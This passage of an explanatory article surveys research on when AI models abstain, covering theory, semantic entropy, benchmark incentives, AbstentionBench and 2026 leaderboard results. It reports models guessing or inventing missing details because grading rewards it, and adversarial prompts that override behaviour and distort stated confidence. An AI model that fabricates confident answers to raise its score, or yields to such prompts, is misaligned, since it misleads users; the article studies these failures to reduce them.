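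The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features $n$ grows. The extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of rounds with a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table gives these factors for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Features | Extra risk of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
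| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 512 | 99% | 99% |

With 512 features, a common size for the last layer of a deep network, the system would ask for help nearly every time and still have no useful guarantee. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), covers systems whose actions change the situations they face later. Its agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, again assuming local generalization.

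### Assumptions that deep networks do not meet

Deep networks are too flexible for most of these guarantees to be useful. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that standard image networks could fit their training pictures perfectly even with random labels. A class that can do this has a VC dimension at least as large as the training set, so the limit of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ is above 100% and rules nothing out. If the network can also fit any labels on the new pictures, the strictest rule abstains on all of them. Rejectron would find, in its first round, a network that agrees with $h$ on every training picture and disagrees on every new one, so it would also abstain on the whole batch.

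The theorem in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) comes closer to real networks. It covers streams with injected inputs and arbitrary labels, and it applies to networks whose units output only 0 or 1, though most modern networks use units with a continuous range of outputs. The system's mistakes exceed those of the best network in the class by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and so do its false abstentions. But the limits are very loose. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the limit on false abstentions in a million rounds contains a term of about 780 million for each unit in the first layer, before any constant factor.

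Rejectron also needs a training procedure that always finds the rule with the fewest errors, and the usual training of deep networks doesn't guarantee this. Kalai and Kanade note that similar methods have been useful with neural networks in practice, but without the theoretical guarantees.

Engineers also cannot assume that some function in the hypothesis class labels every input correctly. Real labels contain mistakes, and *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) needs a separate analysis for noisy labels even for simple thresholds. The assumption also fails when new label classes appear or the relation between inputs and labels changes.

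Engineers could reduce the flexibility by freezing a network's features and training only a linear classifier on top. With 512 features, the classifier's VC dimension is 513. With a million training examples, Rejectron's errors and false abstentions are then limited to about 15% each. If each abstention instead carries a penalty, the added loss from learning is limited to about 2% of the penalty for an error.

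The guarantee now depends on the features, because some linear rule has to be right for every input, including unfamiliar ones. If the features describe only the background, no linear rule can reliably tell the cow on the beach from a camel, and local generalization fails too. Neither the training data nor the unlabelled pictures would reveal the problem, because the rules that fit the training data could all classify the cow as a camel.

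## Language models that can say "I don't know"

Large language models are even more flexible than image networks, so guarantees based on VC dimension are not useful for them. But unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels, they can answer "I don't know", so they can abstain without a separate selection function. Whether they do so at the right times depends largely on how developers train and test them.

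### What changes when the answer is text

The same answer can have many wordings, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so the probability of one wording isn't the probability of the answer.

Some questions also can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. More training data wouldn't help, but the model can ask for the weight, which is more useful than not answering.

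A model can also abstain in part by answering what it can and pointing out what is missing or mistaken in the rest of the question. This makes abstention harder to measure, because someone has to read each reply and judge whether it counts as abstaining.

### Signals of uncertainty in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, which is the signal of the model's confidence that takes the least computation. But it penalizes long replies. For example, a reply of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of only 36%.

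A language model's probabilities can be well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, where the reply is a single letter and wording and length don't matter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after its initial training on text. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, made its calibration worse.

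Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any wording and needs no access to the model's internal numbers. But a stated "80%" is also generated text, and it need not match how often the model is right. Kirichenko and colleagues cite evidence that larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities with the right prompt, but also cite several other studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or didn't carry over to new tasks.

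In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used a measure called semantic entropy to deal with the problem of wording. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the replies to vary.
2. Put two replies in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model can judge this.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the replies as its probability.

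Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. Treating every wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a nine-to-one split and an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the model had named four different cities in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, both methods would give 1.85 bits, so only grouping by meaning distinguishes a model that is guessing from one that varies its phrasing.

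Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping replies by meaning. The method requires generating and comparing several replies, and it can't detect an error the model makes consistently. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and nine replies in ten are "Sydney", the semantic entropy is just as low as when nine in ten are "Canberra". Deep ensembles have the same weakness when all their members learn the same shortcut.

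### A default that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes part of the mechanism behind "I don't know" in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some internal features make the model more likely to reply that it can't answer, and they are active by default. When a question names someone well known, other features respond to the familiar name and suppress this default.

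The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference if a name is familiar but the fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written. Familiarity seems to work as a shortcut because recognising a name usually goes together with knowing facts about the person. The evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, so it shows that such a mechanism can exist, but not how many of a model's errors it explains.

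### Why training on text produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers trace such guesses to both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text, and post-training, in which developers adjust its behaviour.

The explanation for pretraining concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, since nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appears there. A model that imitates the text will give dates for these people too, about as often as the text gives dates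 in general, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Their theorem makes this precise. Let $s$ be the share of facts that appear once, $m$ the number of possible wrong answers to each question, $N$ the number of training examples, and $\delta$ a measure of the model's miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

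A perfectly calibrated model trained on a hundred million examples must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong when $s = 20\%$ and $m = 364$. In 2025, Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on small models and found that hallucinations increased with the share of facts that appeared only once.

A model can avoid the limit by abstaining whenever it lacks the fact, but then it no longer matches the frequencies in its training text, so $\delta$ is large. Because a model can abstain, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. For example, a database of questions and answers never hallucinates if it replies "I don't know" to every other question. Post-training could in principle move a language model toward abstaining when it lacks the fact, and they devote the second half of their argument to why it often doesn't.

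### Why grading rewards guesses

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for both an error and "I don't know", so guessing never loses points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with errors.

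Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 8 right. The first scores 60% on the benchmark and the second scores 68%, so a developer who wants to top the leaderboard will prefer the model that guesses.

The proposed remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

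$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. This is Chow's rule with the penalty chosen to produce a given threshold.

For $t = 75\%$, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score for other cases.

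| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t = 0$) | Penalty 1 ($t = 50\%$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 75\%$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 90\%$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3 points per error, the guessing model loses 96 points for its 32 errors and scores −28, while the cautious model still scores 60.

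Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that benchmarks should state the threshold, because otherwise nothing specifies how cautious a model should be, and no single model can be best for every user. They also suggest adding the penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucinations has little influence if all the others reward guessing.

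### Objections to the incentive argument

Benchmarks may not be the main reason models guess. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on these ratings would learn to sound sure even if every benchmark penalized errors. This incentive adds to the one from benchmarks, so changing the benchmarks alone may not be enough.

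A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model has a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If its internal confidence is 95% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, it will still answer and lose points.

Longer replies are harder to fit into the scheme. The theory counts a biography with forty correct statements and one false one as an error. Kalai and colleagues accept that it would be natural to consider degrees of error here, and that the theory doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user left unstated. Giving the model a search engine reduces errors but doesn't change the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

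The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in how they treat wrong answers, and compare how often the copies abstain. AbstentionBench includes roughly half of this test.

### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues started with 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining was the right response to at least some questions. They made three more by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting the information that came before the final question. The finished benchmark has 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups:

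- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information is incomplete;
- it isn't clear what the user wants.

Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to classify each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. They also checked for unnecessary abstentions and found few.

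In tests of 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing patient details. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion, although larger models usually do much better on ordinary benchmarks.

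To find out where the problem arises, they tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example replies and then on people's preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing background information. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (mainly mathematics), made abstention worse.

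This follows from the incentive argument, because the reward at that stage is for correct results. But the tasks also contained few or no unanswerable questions, so the model may have learned that every problem has a solution, and this result can't separate the two explanations. A penalty for errors would correct the incentive but might do little to change that assumption.

Models trained to reason at length before answering showed the same effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions solved more problems but were worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. They abstained less well even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. When a problem lacked information, they often made it up and solved the completed problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to as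 many as 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Changing o1's reasoning effort had mixed results.

The reasoning text often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. If so, the models need to make better use of a signal they already have, which should be easier than creating one. A system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) describing when to abstain raised recall with few extra false abstentions.

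These models are all old now, so their recall figures are a poor guide to current models. The comparisons between training stages remain relevant because they show the effect of rewards for checkable answers, which developers still use.

### Rewarding honest confidence

One way to correct the incentive is to build confidence into the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model give both an answer and a stated confidence $q$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

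$$z - (q - z)^2.$$

The squared term penalizes confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

That last property would be lost if the penalty were the cross-entropy loss instead of a square. An answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score zero. The model would therefore learn to give absurd answers with 0% confidence.

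The squared penalty also encourages a model to state higher confidence on questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 50% chance on the rest. Stating 70% every time would be perfectly calibrated and earn an average reward of 0.49, but stating 90% on the first half and 50% on the rest would earn 0.53. Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse.

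### Giving up partway

When a model reasons at length, a system can also choose when to abstain, because it need not wait for the model to finish. Abstaining before the reasoning starts saves the most computation, but it is hard to predict from the question alone where the reasoning will go wrong. Waiting for the full answer gives the most information but saves no computation. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the system stop at any token.

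A right answer has a value of 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention some value $r$ in between. At each token, a small added network uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops and abstains as soon as this chance falls below $r$. With $r = 0.3$, it would abandon a solution that starts with a 60% chance of success and drops to 20% after a mistake.

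If the estimates were exact, this rule would never do worse than always answering. It could do worse than a rule that checks once at a fixed later point, because it abandons some solutions that would have recovered from a bad start.

The table shows accuracy on hard mathematics problems from OlympiadBench when the system answered only 10% of them.

| Model | Answering everything | Best rival method | Stopping partway |
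|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The improvement is large, but the loss of coverage is severe. Phi-3 could solve 16 problems in 100, but at this setting the system delivered only about 6 correct solutions, along with about 4 wrong ones. With a perfect ordering, all 10 would have been correct. Even when it abstained this often, the system saved 92–95% as much computation as methods that decide from the question alone.

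### Answering only what several models would say

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a different reason to abstain. A model's output can be harmful in a way nobody can detect by reading it, such as code with a well-hidden weakness. The paper assumes that several models are available and that some are safe, but that nobody knows which.

The method draws a reply from one of the models at random and looks up the probability that each model gives that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects the reply, it tries again, and it abstains after a set number of failed tries.

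Suppose there are three models and $s = 2$. The models assign probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50% to a harmless reply. The two lowest average 35% and all three average 40%, so the system accepts this reply 35/40 = 87.5% of the time. Now suppose a compromised model assigns a probability of 60% to a harmful reply, while the other two assign it 0.1% each. The two lowest average 0.1% and all three average about 20%, so the system accepts this reply 0.5% of the time.

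In any one try, the chance of producing a particular reply is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't be more than its average probability under any $s$ models, including the safest $s$. The risk in each try is therefore no higher than the average risk of the safest $s$ models, even though nobody can identify them.

The guarantee limits the number of abstentions only if the safe models tend to give the same replies. This condition is hard to meet for text, because two good models may word a long answer differently and give each other's wording almost no probability. The method also offers no protection if all the models are unsafe, and the risk adds up over repeated use. For factual questions, the method would accept a widely shared false belief as easily as a true one.

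### Leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

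When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A later version dropped questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 and two Google models on the same version.

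The rest of the table is calculated from these figures. The last two columns show the score under the heavier penalties that would suit thresholds of 75% and 90%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Net score | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 7% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 48 | 13 | −90 |
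| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable is clearly best if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains. With a penalty of 3, it is about level with the two Gemini models. With a penalty of 9, the ranking changes completely and Argon, which withholds half its answers, comes first. The recalculation is a little unfair to the Claude models, since they might abstain more often if the instructions stated a heavier penalty. But it shows why we can't tell from a single ranking which model is most reliable.

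Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, rather than among all the answers it gave. Fable's rate works out to about 57%, although only 13% of its answers are wrong. A model that can answer almost nothing correctly can still have a very low rate if it declines nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

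The hallucination rate also varies with the settings and the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high reasoning, which fits the AbstentionBench finding that more reasoning can reduce abstention. Argon's rate is 4% on the new questions but was 15% on the old ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score on the old questions, 42 and 43. Astra got more right, 63% to Argon's 50%, but it also guessed much more, with a hallucination rate of 51%.

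Some of the change that Kalai and colleagues asked for has therefore happened. Omniscience is one of the nine tests in the company's main ranking, so wrong guesses now count against a model on a prominent leaderboard. Artificial Analysis also lets models decline to answer in its version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know". The low rates of the Gemini models show that a leading model can abstain often and still rank highly. They don't show that the new scoring caused the change, since Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious.

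### Manipulated prompts and the people who read the answers

The Omniscience questions are straightforward, and a model that abstains well on them may not do so when someone is trying to change its confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tested such attempts in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Small wording changes that kept the meaning could seriously distort the model's stated confidence, as could added text designed to override its usual behaviour. Both often changed its answer too. Common defences mostly failed, and some made the problem worse.

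Stated confidence is therefore an unsafe basis for an abstention rule when users or outside documents can influence the prompt. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt of a few sentences made models abstain more often, so other sentences can presumably make them abstain less. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) suggests treating an answer as uncertain if it changes when the prompt changes slightly. This could catch some manipulation, but not a prompt that makes the model consistently confident in the same wrong answer.

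When a model abstains, the question passes to a person, so that person's willingness to say "I don't know" also matters. In 2026 experiments with 3,132 participants, access to AI answers made people less willing to say it. A person may then guess at a question the model declined to answer, and wrong guesses make abstention less useful, just as a radiologist's errors do.
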